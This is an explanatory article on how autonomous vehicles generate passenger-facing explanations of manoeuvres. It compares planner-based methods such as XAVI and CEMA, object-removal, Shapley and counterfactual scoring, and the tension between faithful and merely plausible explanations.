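# How an autonomous vehicle can explain a manoeuvre to its passenger: weighing nearby objects and describing them in natural language

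## What it means to explain a driving decision

Passengers in an autonomous vehicle often cannot tell why it has just braked or changed lane. Researchers have built systems that give them a reason, in speech or on a screen, usually by naming the things on the road that led to the action. *Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (Omeiza, Webb and colleagues, 2021) defines an explanation as information that gives all or part of the reason for an outcome, in a form its audience can understand. The survey covers many audiences, including accident investigators, insurers and the engineers who write the software. Passengers take no part in the driving and may not know how the system works. *Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems* (Tekkesinoglu, Habibovic and Kunze, 2024) therefore separates explanations in simple language or pictures, for the general public, from accounts of algorithms and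 sensor data, which help engineers improve a model.

Suppose the ego vehicle (the autonomous vehicle whose behaviour is being explained) is in the right lane of a road with two lanes in the same direction, and its route goes straight on. Vehicle 1, ahead of it in the left lane, cuts into the right lane and then slows down to turn right at the next junction. A van is approaching from behind in the left lane, and a car is parked at the kerb. The ego vehicle moves left, and the passenger asks why. Most of this scene comes from a simulated test in *A Human-Centric Method for Generating Causal Explanations in Natural Language* (Gyevnar, Tamborski and colleagues, 2022), which presents an explanation system called XAVI. The van and the parked car are added here so that the scene includes something to weigh and something an explanation might leave out.

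### How the car arrives at the manoeuvre

The conventional driving system is a chain of modules. Kapse (2026), in *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*, lists five: sensing, perception, prediction, planning and control. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) supply raw data. Perception turns this data into a list of objects, meaning anything the planner may react to: road users, traffic lights, signs, obstacles and free stretches of lane. Prediction estimates what the road users will do next. Because Vehicle 1 has just moved right and is slowing, the prediction is that it will probably turn right.

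The planner chooses the ego vehicle's next manoeuvre and its trajectory. A manoeuvre is a driving action that a passenger would recognise, here a change to the left lane. The trajectory is the planned sequence of future positions and speeds that carries out the manoeuvre. The control system then converts the trajectory into steering, throttle and braking. Passengers' questions are nearly always about the manoeuvre, not details of the trajectory such as the car's exact position after two seconds.

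This design is very convenient for explanation because it produces intermediate results that a second program can read, including the list of objects, the predictions and perhaps the alternatives that the planner rejected. A separate planner is not necessarily intelligible, though. Kenny, Tomov and Shah (2024) observe that self-driving cars increasingly rely on deep neural networks for planning, and such a network can be opaque even when its input is a clear list of objects.

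A driving vision-language-action (VLA) model takes in camera images and outputs both text and a trajectory, doing the work of several modules. In *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trace the move to such models to two problems with the modular chain: its hand-designed interfaces fail in unusual scenes, and perception errors grow as they pass from one module to the next. Earlier networks that mapped images straight to driving actions removed the interfaces but gave no reasons for their actions. Many newer models write a description or a chain of reasoning before they produce a control output, as *BLUE* (2026) notes. This text looks like a ready-made explanation, but there may be no separate planner that someone could query to check it. Hu and colleagues also describe a dual-system design, in which a slower language model gives guidance and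 a faster planner produces the trajectory.

Some commercial systems combine both approaches. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes components that exchange explicit objects and road elements as well as learned embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that people cannot readily interpret. A separate onboard layer checks the trajectories. An explanation system for such a car could name the explicit objects, but the embeddings may also have carried information that shaped the decision and has no obvious name.

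### From the decision to the sentence

To explain the lane change, a system has to record the decision, score each object's significance (how much it mattered to the chosen manoeuvre), choose which objects to mention, describe them, and phrase a sentence. XAVI does all of this. Its planner simulates many possible plans, and XAVI keeps the results, ranks the causes and effects it finds in them, and passes the highest-ranked ones to a fixed grammar. For the lane change, its explanation is roughly that the car would probably have reached its goal more slowly by going straight, because vehicle 1 was probably moving right and then turning off.

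Some information is lost before the record begins. Kapse points out that object detection typically outputs only a box and a class label. If vehicle 1 had its indicator on but perception passed on only "car" and a position, no later step can recover the indicator. A language model might still mention one, since turning cars usually have one flashing, but it would be inventing a detail that happens to be true.

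The record can also leave out too much. In *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026), a language model decides whether the car should volunteer an explanation, using a short text summary of the scene. The summary leaves out objects more than 50 metres away, so it would not mention a van closing quickly from 60 metres back. Having no record at all is worse. Omeiza and colleagues warn that most driving datasets contain video of the road but nothing about the car's internal state, and they doubt that explanation methods designed on such data will be very faithful to the vehicle. A model trained on human captions of such video learns the reasons a human would give.

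Scoring also loses information, but less visibly. One number per object suggests that each object contributed separately, which is doubtful in the lane-change scene. Without vehicle 1 in the way, the ego vehicle would have no reason to enter the left lane, and the van would hardly matter. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) note that explanations that mark the important parts of an input assume those parts contribute independently, but they do not endorse this assumption.

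Choosing what to mention means deliberately leaving information out. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a review of research on how people explain things to one another, Miller (2017) reports that people rarely expect the complete cause of an event and are good at picking out one or two causes from many. Gyevnar and colleagues found that the sentences they generated carried more information but were harder to follow when they included more causes and effects. No passenger will miss a mention of the parked car, but leaving out the van is more questionable, because a nervous passenger may have been watching it.

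Gyevnar and colleagues concede that XAVI's vocabulary can hide what matters, because it describes other vehicles by large actions such as changing lane or turning off. XAVI gave the same cause, that vehicle 1 moves right and turns off, for both a delay and a possible collision. The relevant facts are that vehicle 1 slows down, which causes the delay, and that it cuts in suddenly, which could cause the collision.

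The last step is phrasing the explanation, which can be done with a fixed grammar or a language model. A fixed grammar can only arrange the content it receives, and XAVI's grammar uses words like "probably" to mark uncertain predictions. A language model writes more naturally, but it can omit the "probably" or add a cause that no earlier step supplied.

### A sensible reason that played no part

"The car is moving into the left lane" describes the manoeuvre but gives no reason for it. Omeiza and colleagues therefore class "what are you doing?" as a non-causal question and "why did you do X?" as a causal one. Even an answer to a why-question can leave out how the decision was made. Miller, following earlier authors, distinguishes an explanation of how a decision came about from a justification, which shows why the decision was good and need not aim to describe the actual process.

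Suppose the passenger asks about the lane change and the vehicle answers, "I moved left to give the parked car more room." This is a sensible reason, since a parked car's door can open without warning. But suppose the planner only compared staying behind vehicle 1 with going round it, and the parked car affected neither option. The answer would then justify the manoeuvre quite well but misstate why the planner chose it.

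The explanation is also well grounded, meaning that the sensor data support what it says about the scene. There is a parked car, and moving left does leave it more room, so checking the sentence against the camera images would reveal no error. Conversely, if perception mistakes a shadow for a pedestrian and the car brakes, "there was a pedestrian ahead" correctly reports why the car braked but is false about the road.

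Jacovi and Goldberg give the standard names for two properties of an explanation. Plausibility is how convincing it is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the decision. The parked-car sentence has only plausibility. Their example of how this happens is a separate text generator that learns from explanations written by humans. It will get good at sounding like them, but nothing guarantees that its output has any connection with the model whose decision it explains. In driving, *Seeing Is Not Steering* (2026) investigates whether the facts that a vision-language model states about a scene influence a planner's decisions at all.

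Asking passengers to rate the sentence would not expose the fault. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, because if they understood the model they would not need the explanation. Better performance by users does not prove that an explanation is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn when to rely on it and would do better at their task, although the highlighting does not reflect how the system reached its answers.

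Miller allows that if the purpose of an explanation is to create trust, persuading the listener could in some cases matter more than conveying the true cause. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) is much more critical, and treats the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations as an ethical issue. Persuasion also has a practical drawback. A passenger who wrongly believes the car swung out for a parked car will expect it to do the same for the next one, and when it drives closely past, has to conclude that something is wrong with the car. Explanations help people anticipate what a vehicle will do only to the extent that they are faithful, or happen to give the same information as a faithful explanation.

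An explanation probably cannot be completely faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg say that an explanation approximates the process and so loses information by definition, and they propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. XAVI shows what a respectable degree might look like. It is a post-hoc method, meaning that a process separate from the planner constructs the explanation after the decision, but it uses the planner's own simulations and adds nothing to them. Gyevnar and colleagues, who call faithfulness "soundness", still say they cannot claim it fully without a formal proof, since XAVI omits some of the planner's inner workings, such as the individual time steps of each simulation. The difficulty is greater with neural networks because nobody can observe their decision process directly. Researchers therefore use indirect tests that rest on different assumptions, and *Enhancing Understanding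 of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls the validation of faithfulness an open problem.

### Why this rather than that

A faithful answer can still fail to address what the person asked. Miller's best-known claim is that people who ask why an event P happened want to know why it happened rather than some other event Q. Following the philosopher Peter Lipton, he calls P the "fact" and Q the "foil". A contrastive explanation addresses the difference between them. His example is the question "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the foil is leaving the door closed, but a bad one if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, since being hot is a reason to do either.

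The lane change works the same way. If the passenger means "rather than carrying on in the right lane", the answer is vehicle 1, which was slowing down. If the passenger has seen the van in the mirror and means "rather than letting that van go by first", the answer is the van's distance and speed. Vehicle 1 doesn't explain that choice, because it was a reason to move left whether the car went before the van or after it. An object's significance therefore depends on the foil, so the van may come first in one answer and be left out of another, even when the scene and the decision are the same.

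Contrast also makes a decision easier to explain. The ego vehicle's route, its speed and the road layout are all among the causes of the lane change, but they are the same whether the vehicle moves left or stays in its lane, so an explanation can leave them out. Miller reports Lipton's point that answering a contrastive question requires only the causes that differ between fact and foil. Reading "why P?" as "why P rather than not-P?" doesn't shorten the answer, because it still requires all the causes of P.

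A system can find the difference by working out what would have happened in the foil. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) gives the example of a vehicle that took road A. If it had taken another route, the journey would have been longer, so the reason for taking road A is that it saved time. Such an imagined case is a counterfactual, a version of the scene or the decision with one thing changed. Miller reserves that word for cases in which a cause is absent, to avoid confusion with the foil, but work on planners commonly uses it for an alternative decision too.

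Miller notes that Van Bouwel and Weber dispute that every why-question is contrastive. They hold that people ask some of them about a plain fact, usually out of curiosity, and that these call for an unbroken causal chain. A passenger on a first ride might well ask such a question. But the evidence from planning and driving suggests that why-questions are usually contrastive. *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (2026) cites several studies in which people's questions about plans were contrastive, and Tekkesinoglu and colleagues report an experiment in which answers to "why not?" questions did most to help people understand a vehicle. They also cite a finding that people agree more on the need for an explanation after a near-crash than in ordinary driving. That fits Miller's account, in which people mostly ask about what they did not expect, and the foil is what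 they did expect.

Passengers seldom state the foil, the alternative they are comparing against. Miller suggests that a system could infer it from what would have been normal in the situation. For a car travelling straight along the right lane, that is presumably to keep going. XAVI assumes that the question already specifies the alternative, and Gyevnar and colleagues leave open how to identify the manoeuvre a passenger has in mind. They also raise the case in which the planner's search did not include that manoeuvre. For example, a passenger who thinks the car should have pulled in behind the parked car may be asking about something the planner never evaluated, in which case the record contains nothing to compare with the lane change.

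## Scoring objects by questioning the planner

If the planner's record contains nothing about the alternative a passenger has in mind, a system may still be able to rerun the planner with an object removed or moving differently, and check whether the ego vehicle still makes the same manoeuvre. This is easiest with a planner that already simulates many versions of the next few seconds. XAVI and its successor, CEMA, both explain a planner of this type, called IGP2.

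### How IGP2 chooses a manoeuvre

In *Interpretable Goal-based Prediction and Planning for Autonomous Driving*, Albrecht, Brewitt and colleagues (2020) assume that every other vehicle is heading for one of a few possible goals, such as the far end of a connecting road, and that it gets there using manoeuvres from a fixed list: following a lane, changing lane, turning, giving way and stopping. Their system, IGP2, chains these manoeuvres into "macro actions". Exiting right, for example, means following the lane to the turning, giving way and then turning.

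Goal recognition comes first. For each vehicle and each possible goal, IGP2 finds the best trajectory from the vehicle's first observed position to the goal. It then finds the best trajectory that includes everything the vehicle has done since. If the vehicle really has that goal, the two trajectories should earn nearly the same reward. The likelihood of the observed driving, given the goal, is

L = exp(β(r_observed − r_best))

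where r_best is the reward of the best trajectory, r_observed is the reward of the one that includes the observed driving, and β is a scaling constant that Albrecht and colleagues set to 1. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that vehicle 1's move into the right lane costs it 1.1 units of reward if it is going straight on and nothing if it is turning right. The likelihoods are then 0.33 and 1. If both goals were equally probable beforehand, vehicle 1 now has a 0.75 chance of turning right and a 0.25 chance of going straight on.

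The second stage, Monte Carlo tree search, tries out plans for the ego vehicle. Each simulation begins by drawing a goal and a trajectory for every other vehicle, using the probabilities from goal recognition. The ego vehicle then takes one macro action after another until it reaches its goal, collides or hits a depth limit. Fast, smooth driving earns a high reward and a collision earns −1, and the search uses the reward to update the value of each macro action it tried. Later simulations favour the macro actions with higher values but still explore others. Albrecht and colleagues ran 30 simulations every second, and the planner then took the macro action with the highest value.

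They also wrote explanations for their four test scenarios by hand, in a figure caption. Their explanation of the lane change depends on vehicle 1's own move to the right, which would be irrational if vehicle 1 were going straight on. XAVI and CEMA try to produce such explanations automatically, and their developers treat the handwritten ones as the correct answers. The test is not very independent, since Albrecht and Gyevnar co-wrote all three papers.

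### XAVI's ranking

XAVI starts from the finished search. From the simulations it estimates p(ω), the probability of each sequence of macro actions ω that the ego vehicle might take. It also estimates p(ω | g, s), the same probability given that a particular vehicle has goal g and follows trajectory s. The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far apart the two distributions are:

D = Σ p(ω) log₂ [ p(ω) / p(ω | g, s) ]

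The sum runs over all the sequences, and the result is in bits. It is zero when knowing the vehicle's goal and trajectory does not change the probabilities.

To see how this works, suppose the ego vehicle has only two options, changing left and staying in its lane. The numbers here and in the later versions of this scene are illustrative and do not come from XAVI. Vehicle 1 exits right with probability 0.75, in which case the ego vehicle changes left with probability 0.95. It goes straight on with probability 0.25, in which case the ego vehicle changes left with probability 0.35. Overall, the probability of changing left is 0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.35 = 0.80. The divergences are:

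- exits right: 0.80 log₂(0.80/0.95) + 0.20 log₂(0.20/0.05) ≈ 0.20 bits
- goes straight on: 0.80 log₂(0.80/0.35) + 0.20 log₂(0.20/0.65) ≈ 0.61 bits

XAVI sorts these values from smallest to largest and passes the first behaviour, "exits right", to its grammar. Gyevnar and colleagues take the smallest change to mark the most important cause. They reason that p(ω) already reflects the best plan given what the other vehicles are expected to do, so they look for the behaviour that changes it least.

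The answer is correct in this case, but partly by luck. The overall distribution is an average of the conditional ones, weighted by how probable each behaviour is, so the conditional distribution for a very probable behaviour tends to be close to the overall one, whatever the behaviour's effect. If vehicle 1 were equally likely to exit or go straight on, with everything else unchanged, the overall probability of changing left would be 0.65, and the divergences would be about 0.63 bits for "exits right" and 0.27 bits for "goes straight on". XAVI would then name vehicle 1 going straight on as the cause of the lane change, although that behaviour makes it much less likely.

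Sorting across vehicles has a similar problem. A distant car might have two possible routes, one giving a 0.79 probability of changing left and the other 0.81. Its divergences are both below 0.001 bits but not quite equal, so the rule does not discard the car. Taken literally, the sorting puts it ahead of vehicle 1. Gyevnar and colleagues tested XAVI on two of the IGP2 scenarios, with ten random starts for each. It correctly named vehicle 1 in the lane-change scenario, but a road with many slightly relevant cars would be a harder test.

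Gyevnar and colleagues acknowledge that the divergence measure cannot show whether a vehicle with a single predicted path interacted with the ego vehicle at all. IGP2 predicts only one path for the van, straight along the left lane, so every simulation already includes that behaviour. Conditioning on it changes nothing, and the divergence is zero. XAVI ignores any vehicle whose divergence is the same for all its goals and trajectories, so it leaves the van out of the explanation, even though a completely predictable van can still be dangerously close.

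### Taking an object away

They propose a more robust measure, which is to repeat the search with each vehicle removed in turn and see whether the ego vehicle's actions change. In the illustrative scene, suppose the probability of changing left falls from 0.80 to 0.10 without vehicle 1 and rises to 0.95 without the van. If the score is the probability with the object minus the probability without it, vehicle 1 scores +0.70 and the van −0.15.

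The signs show that vehicle 1 was a reason to move left and the van was a reason not to, so the car could tell the passenger that it moved left because of vehicle 1, although a van was coming up behind. A system that recorded only the planner's final choice would miss the van's influence, because the ego vehicle would most probably move left with or without the van.

Removal also works on planners that have no search to inspect. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez (2026), in *Attention Is Not Relevance*, applied it to PlanT 2.0, a neural network that takes a list of objects and outputs a planned path and speed. They used more than 80,000 scenes from the driving simulator CARLA, deleting each object in turn and measuring the change in both outputs. Their score is

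R = max(Δv / 2.0 m/s, ADE / 1.5 m)

where Δv is the change in planned speed and ADE is the displacement error, the average distance between corresponding points of the two paths. An object is relevant if R is greater than 1. They need both measurements because the same slow car can have different effects on different roads. With one lane in each direction it makes the ego vehicle slow down without changing its path, and with a second lane it may make the ego vehicle change its path without slowing down much.

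The two divisors are there because PlanT 2.0 plans a slightly different speed and path when it receives the same objects in a different order, which should not matter. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez measured these fluctuations and set each divisor at the 99th percentile, so a change counts only if it exceeds nearly all the noise. This is a sensible precaution, and any system that explains a neural planner by removing objects probably needs something like it, but it is rather coarse for a passenger. Two metres per second is about 7 km/h, so a car that makes the ego vehicle slow from 50 to 45 km/h counts as irrelevant on speed alone, even though the passenger may well have felt the braking. R also cannot distinguish a reason for a manoeuvre from a reason against it, because distances have no sign.

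A large removal score shows that the planner relied on an object, but not that it should have. *Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026) defines reliance as the change in the planned trajectory when an object is removed, and calls it spurious if the object could not physically affect the decision. Its example is a distant stationary object away from the ego vehicle's path. If such an object contributes to the planner's decision to brake, an explanation that names it is faithful but will sound absurd to the passenger. Leaving it out would make the explanation more plausible but hide a fault that engineers would want to know about.

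### When either of two cars would have been enough

Removal fails more seriously when causes are redundant. Suppose two slow cars are ahead of the ego vehicle in its lane, one behind the other, and either alone would give a 0.80 probability of changing left. With neither, the probability is 0.10. Removing either car leaves the other in the way, so the probability stays at 0.80 and each car scores 0. The explanation system would report that neither car mattered, even though together they are the reason for the manoeuvre.

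*Self-Supervised Relevance Modelling in Autonomous Driving via Counterfactual Analysis* (Lusvarghi, Gozalvez and Urbano Hidalgo, 2026) describes a T-junction where the ego vehicle needs to turn left but gives way to two approaching vehicles. Either one is enough to hold it back, so removing them one at a time marks both as irrelevant. The paper's method instead starts with an empty road and adds one object at a time. An object's score is the displacement error between the trajectory on the empty road and the trajectory with only that object present. Each approaching vehicle makes the ego vehicle stop on its own, so both count as relevant.

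Adding objects to an empty road has the opposite weakness, though. The van scores 0 when it is alone on the road with the ego vehicle, although it matters once vehicle 1 is there too. Lusvarghi and colleagues leave for future work the question of how objects affect one another's relevance.

Shapley values, which come from game theory, deal with both cases by averaging. The method adds the objects to the empty scene one by one, in every possible order. An object's Shapley value is the average change it makes when added. The two slow cars can be added in two orders. Whichever comes first raises the probability of changing left from 0.10 to 0.80, and the other adds nothing, so each car gets (0.70 + 0) / 2 = 0.35. The values always add up to the total effect, here 0.70.

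The three methods give these scores, again with illustrative numbers, including an assumed probability of 0.10 of changing left when vehicle 1 and the van are both absent.

| Object | Removing it | Adding it to an empty road | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle 1, with the van present | +0.70 | +0.85 | +0.775 |
| The van, with vehicle 1 present | −0.15 | 0 | −0.075 |
| Either of the two slow cars | 0 | +0.70 | +0.35 |

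Only the Shapley values keep every object in these examples. But they are ambiguous, because a value of 0.35 could also belong to a car that contributed half the effect and could not have produced the rest alone. A passenger who hears that "two slow cars" caused the lane change may reasonably think that one would not have been enough. Removing both cars together would reveal the redundancy. A system could test pairs of objects this way, though 30 objects form 435 pairs.

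Shapley values also depend on what it means for an object to be absent. Programs often replace the missing object with a random sample from a dataset or a standard value. *You Mostly Walk Alone* (2021), which applies Shapley values to predicting road users' trajectories, argues that leaving out a neighbouring road user should have the same effect as if they had never been in the scene. This is surely right for traffic, but it is harder to apply to a road sign, because a planner that cannot read a sign faces a different situation from one on a road without signs.

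*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) gives an example in which a vehicle turns right at a junction where a sign shows the direction "right" and the distance "10 miles". One version of the vehicle follows the direction if it can see it and otherwise chooses at random. Another turns right if it sees either the direction "right" or the distance "10 miles", and otherwise chooses at random. With the whole sign visible, both versions turn right. But if the only choices are left and right, the direction gets the full credit of 0.5 in the first version, while the direction and the distance get 0.25 each in the second. Watching the vehicle drive past the sign would never reveal this difference, so somebody has to run the planner with part of the information hidden.

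### Ranking causes across a hundred simulated worlds

CEMA (Causal Explanations in Multi-Agent systems) handles redundancy differently. In *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems*, Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues (2024) keep all the vehicles in the scene but let their behaviour vary, then look for behaviour that tends to occur with the manoeuvre.

The idea comes from psychology. In *Counterfactuals and the Logic of Causal Selection*, Quillien and Lucas (2023) ask why people say that lightning caused a forest fire but seldom mention oxygen, when the fire needed both. According to their model, people imagine other ways things could have gone and judge how strongly each possible cause correlates with the outcome. Oxygen is present in practically every imagined version, with or without a fire, so its correlation with the fire is weak. UC Santa Barbara's *The Psychology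 of Causality* notes that scientists need many observations to compute an effect size, while people make causal judgements about single events. Quillien suggests that imagined alternatives supply the missing data. *Assessing alternative models of counterfactual reasoning* (2026) reports an experiment in which a new model did as well as the leading ones, so CEMA's ranking rests on one good account of human judgement among several.

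CEMA's first algorithm creates the alternatives:

1. It rolls the scene back to a moment before the manoeuvre, so that the ego vehicle has not yet made it.
2. It simulates the traffic forward from there K times, drawing the behaviour of the other vehicles from the planner's predictions. Gyevnar and colleagues used K = 100.
3. For each simulated world, it records the movements of all the vehicles, the ego vehicle's rewards, and whether the ego vehicle made the manoeuvre.

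Some behaviour is so improbable that it might never appear in 100 sampled worlds. CEMA therefore adds 0.1 to the probability of every option and rescales the results to sum to 1. If vehicle 1 has two options with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, these become about 0.91 and 0.09, and the rare behaviour appears in about nine of the 100 worlds instead of one.

The second algorithm has one part for what other vehicles did and another for what the ego vehicle gained. For the other vehicles, CEMA splits each world into the time before the manoeuvre and the time from its start onwards. It describes the vehicles' movements in each period with yes-or-no features, such as whether vehicle 1 slowed down, was slower than the ego vehicle, stopped or turned right. CEMA then fits a logistic regression, a simple statistical model that assigns a weight to each feature, to predict whether the ego vehicle made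 the manoeuvre. The features with the largest weights rank highest. The time split prevents early and late effects from cancelling each other out. In the lane-change scenario, it allowed CEMA to find both that vehicle 1 was initially faster and cut in, and that it later slowed down.

To find the ego vehicle's purpose, CEMA divides the worlds into those with the manoeuvre and those without it, and compares their average rewards. If changing lanes is mostly associated with a shorter journey and has little effect on collisions or comfort, the purpose is to save time. In the lane-change scenario, the time to the goal differed most. When asked why the vehicle will change lanes, CEMA answers that this will decrease the time to the goal. In response to further questions, it explains that vehicle 1 will be slower because it will decelerate and turn right.

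Gyevnar and colleagues model this comparison on randomised trials, but the planner does not choose manoeuvres at random and may be responding to traffic. If the ego vehicle mostly stays in its lane in worlds where vehicle 1 speeds away, staying will look quicker than it would have been behind a slow vehicle 1. The order of the purposes also depends on how the designers have scaled time, comfort and the other rewards.

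The regression has weak points too. "Slower than us" depends partly on the ego vehicle's speed, which may be higher because it has changed lane, so some of that feature's weight could reflect a result of the manoeuvre. The regression also can't give weight to something that is the same in every world. It can give weight to the two slow cars as long as each speeds up in some of the worlds. But CEMA could miss a van that always carries on at the same speed, just as XAVI does, and a broken-down lorry that blocks the lane in all 100 worlds and is the entire reason for the manoeuvre. Removal is the better method for stationary obstacles.

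Besides surveys of how people received the explanations, the evaluation compared CEMA's causes with expert explanations from Albrecht and colleagues for the four IGP2 scenarios. In addition to the lane change, these are a right turn made early because a vehicle on the main road has stopped to let another pass, a roundabout entry made early because the approaching car is about to leave it, and a merge in front of a car that has stopped to leave a gap. CEMA's causes agreed with the expert explanations in all four. In the merging scenario, CEMA also traced the gap back to the stationary vehicle at the head of the queue. If that vehicle had moved, the queue would have moved too and closed the gap.

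Gyevnar and colleagues then expanded the lane-change scene to 20 vehicles and added two lanes, which produced 180 features. CEMA still identified the same main causes. Most of the new vehicles had no influence on the ego vehicle, so the test shows that CEMA can filter out irrelevant vehicles, but not how well it would rank five or six that all mattered.

CEMA also did well in two robustness checks. It identified the causes correctly with far fewer than 100 worlds, even with as few as five. Its weights changed little when Gyevnar and colleagues raised the added constant until the vehicles' predicted behaviours were almost equally probable. They take this to mean that CEMA works even when the predictions are poor. That is somewhat reassuring, but the planner used those predictions to choose its manoeuvre, so a ranking that hardly responds to them may be missing part of the reason for it.

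### Changing how an object moves

Careful drivers also keep an eye on vehicles that are doing nothing yet. In *Object Importance Estimation using Counterfactual Reasoning for Intelligent Driving*, Gupta, Biswas and colleagues (2023) wanted a score that includes them. They first created HOIST, a dataset of 409 short simulated driving videos seen from above. They recruited 188 licensed US drivers to draw boxes around the vehicles and pedestrians they would watch out for if they took over at the end of the clip. At least five people labelled each video, and together they marked 642 important objects, 597 of them vehicles.

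Gupta and colleagues score each vehicle both by removing it and by altering its motion. For removal, they delete the vehicle's points from the lidar data, rerun the driving model LAV, and add up the distances between the old and new trajectories. For altered motion, they change the vehicle's predicted trajectory to make it stop suddenly, speed up, or swerve into a neighbouring lane. They make the same changes to the ego vehicle's trajectory, in case it needs an emergency manoeuvre. If the two vehicles would come too close, the other vehicle gets a score, which is higher the sooner this would happen. The final score is the larger of the rescaled removal and altered-motion scores. Pedestrians move too freely for this to work well, so they are scored by distance.

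They measured agreement with the drivers' labels using average precision, which is 1 when every important object ranks above every unimportant one.

| Method | Average precision |
|---|---|
| Removal and altered motion together | 0.710 |
| Distance from the ego vehicle | 0.630 |
| Altered motion only | 0.621 |
| Attention weights from the planner PlanT | 0.572 |
| Removal only | 0.466 |
| Everything equally important | 0.159 |

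The swerve contributed more than the other two altered motions. Removing it lowered the full method's result to 0.565, perhaps because the swerve gives high scores to vehicles in the lanes next to the ego vehicle.

Removal does badly on HOIST, worse than simply measuring distance. HOIST measures what people would watch rather than what matters to the planner, so this result is not damning. Lusvarghi and colleagues give the example of a car that stops at a junction and gives way to the ego vehicle. HOIST's annotators would mark that car as important because it might pull out, but in Lusvarghi and colleagues' own test such a car does not alter the planned trajectory at all. Removal therefore gives it a score of zero, which is correct when a passenger asks why the ego vehicle braked.

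A further drawback of altered motion as an explanation is that it checks only whether two trajectories would come too close, not whether the planner took that danger into account. In the lane-change scene, it might give the van a high score because the van could speed up. The sentence "I moved over early in case the van sped up" would then be plausible and well grounded, but unfaithful unless the planner had also considered that possibility. Altered motion is better suited to telling a passenger what to watch. It could provide evidence about the decision if the system reran the planner with the faster van.

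Another option is to remove a vehicle's decision but keep the vehicle in the scene. Howard and Kunze (2023), in *Simulation-Based Counterfactual Causal Discovery on Real World Driver Behaviour*, did this for human drivers on German motorways. To test whether one driver slowed down because the driver ahead did, they simulate the scene with both decisions, with each decision alone, and with neither. They infer a causal link if the driver behind would have crashed by not slowing down after the driver ahead did, but would have been safe had neither slowed down. This would allow a more exact explanation of the lane change, because vehicle 1 caused the trouble by cutting in and braking, and its presence alone would have been harmless.

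Howard and Kunze tried the method on 3,396 scenes, each with one vehicle following another and a third in a separate lane. The version based only on collisions scored 0.649 on F1, a measure that penalises both missed links and false alarms. The best method that relied on observation alone scored about 0.2 lower. A version that also rewarded speed and a comfortable distance scored 0.514, which suggests that avoiding a crash is easier to model than a driver's other motives. A follow-up, *Generating Causal Explanations of Vehicular Agent Behavioural Interactions with Learnt Reward Profiles* (2025), learns those motives from data and uses them to test in a similar way whether one action was necessary for another.

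### Simulators, strange scenes and computing time

All these methods replace part of the real scene with something that did not happen, so the answer can be no better than the replacement. Howard and Kunze accept that needing a simulator is a limitation, but argue that one can be built from a fairly small and well-established body of knowledge. This is true of how cars move but less true of how drivers decide, which their simulator also has to assume.

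In their CEMA paper, Gyevnar and colleagues reply that suitable models are widely available, since a planner, a trained driving policy or a model fitted to recorded traffic will work. There is a stronger reply when the simulator belongs to the planner, as it does with IGP2. The planner used this simulator to choose its manoeuvre, so the simulator's errors are part of the true explanation. If IGP2 wrongly expected vehicle 1 to turn right, that expectation is why the ego vehicle changed lane. This second reply does not apply to a system that explains one company's planner with another company's traffic model.

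Unrealistic scenes are a bigger worry for neural planners. In one of Gupta and colleagues' failures, deleting a black truck made LAV plan to slow down, as if the truck's presence had been a reason to keep driving. They treat this as an error by the driving model and suggest that such cases could help find its weaknesses. Deletion can also make the remaining traffic behave oddly. Lusvarghi and colleagues take each vehicle's future movements from a simulation of the full scene and then place the vehicle on an otherwise empty road, where it may brake for a car that is no longer there.

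CEMA avoids some of this by keeping every vehicle and sampling futures that start from the observed scene. Gyevnar and colleagues argue that any reasonably expressive model will produce alternatives that are possible and tied to the facts. However, CEMA's added constant works against this by making unlikely behaviour more common than the planner predicted. Models that drive directly from camera images have no object list to edit, so researchers have to erase an object from the pictures and run the model again, as in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026).

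Questioning the planner also takes time. Lusvarghi and colleagues report that Autoware, an open-source driving system, needs about 160 milliseconds to plan a new trajectory, and they give 127 and 150 milliseconds for two earlier methods. A car may detect 30 objects with its own sensors, so testing each of them once in Autoware would take almost five seconds. Exact Shapley values are impractical for that many objects. *Super Agents and Confounders* (2026) notes that they require 2ⁿ evaluations for n features, so 30 objects would take more than five years of computing at 160 milliseconds per evaluation. Using only the five most likely candidates would reduce this to 32 evaluations, or about five seconds.

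Lusvarghi and colleagues do the replanning in advance. They ran their add-one-object test on 10,000 simulated scenes and trained a small model to predict the resulting displacement error from the vehicles' positions, speeds and predicted paths. The model takes 0.9 milliseconds per object, or 27 milliseconds for 30 objects. Its typical error is about half a metre, on scores between 0 and 10.4 metres. So far it covers only cars at one T-junction without traffic lights. Its scores are also less directly tied to the planner's decision than scores from replanning, because they are predictions of what the planner would do.

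That speed matters if the car uses the scores to decide which objects to track while it drives, as Lusvarghi and colleagues intend. Howard and Kunze's method took 3.16 seconds per scene on average, which would be far too slow for steering but is a tolerable wait for a passenger who has asked a question. The car could also save the scene and start the reruns as soon as it makes an unusual manoeuvre, before anyone asks.

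## Scoring objects by attention, human labels and rules

Rerunning the planner shows what an object changed, but it takes time and isn't possible with every planner. Many explanation systems instead use scores that are quicker to compute. Some use the attention weights inside a neural network, some learn from driving videos that people have labelled, and some apply fixed rules, such as always including the car ahead. Researchers tend to call all of these scores "importance", although they measure different things.

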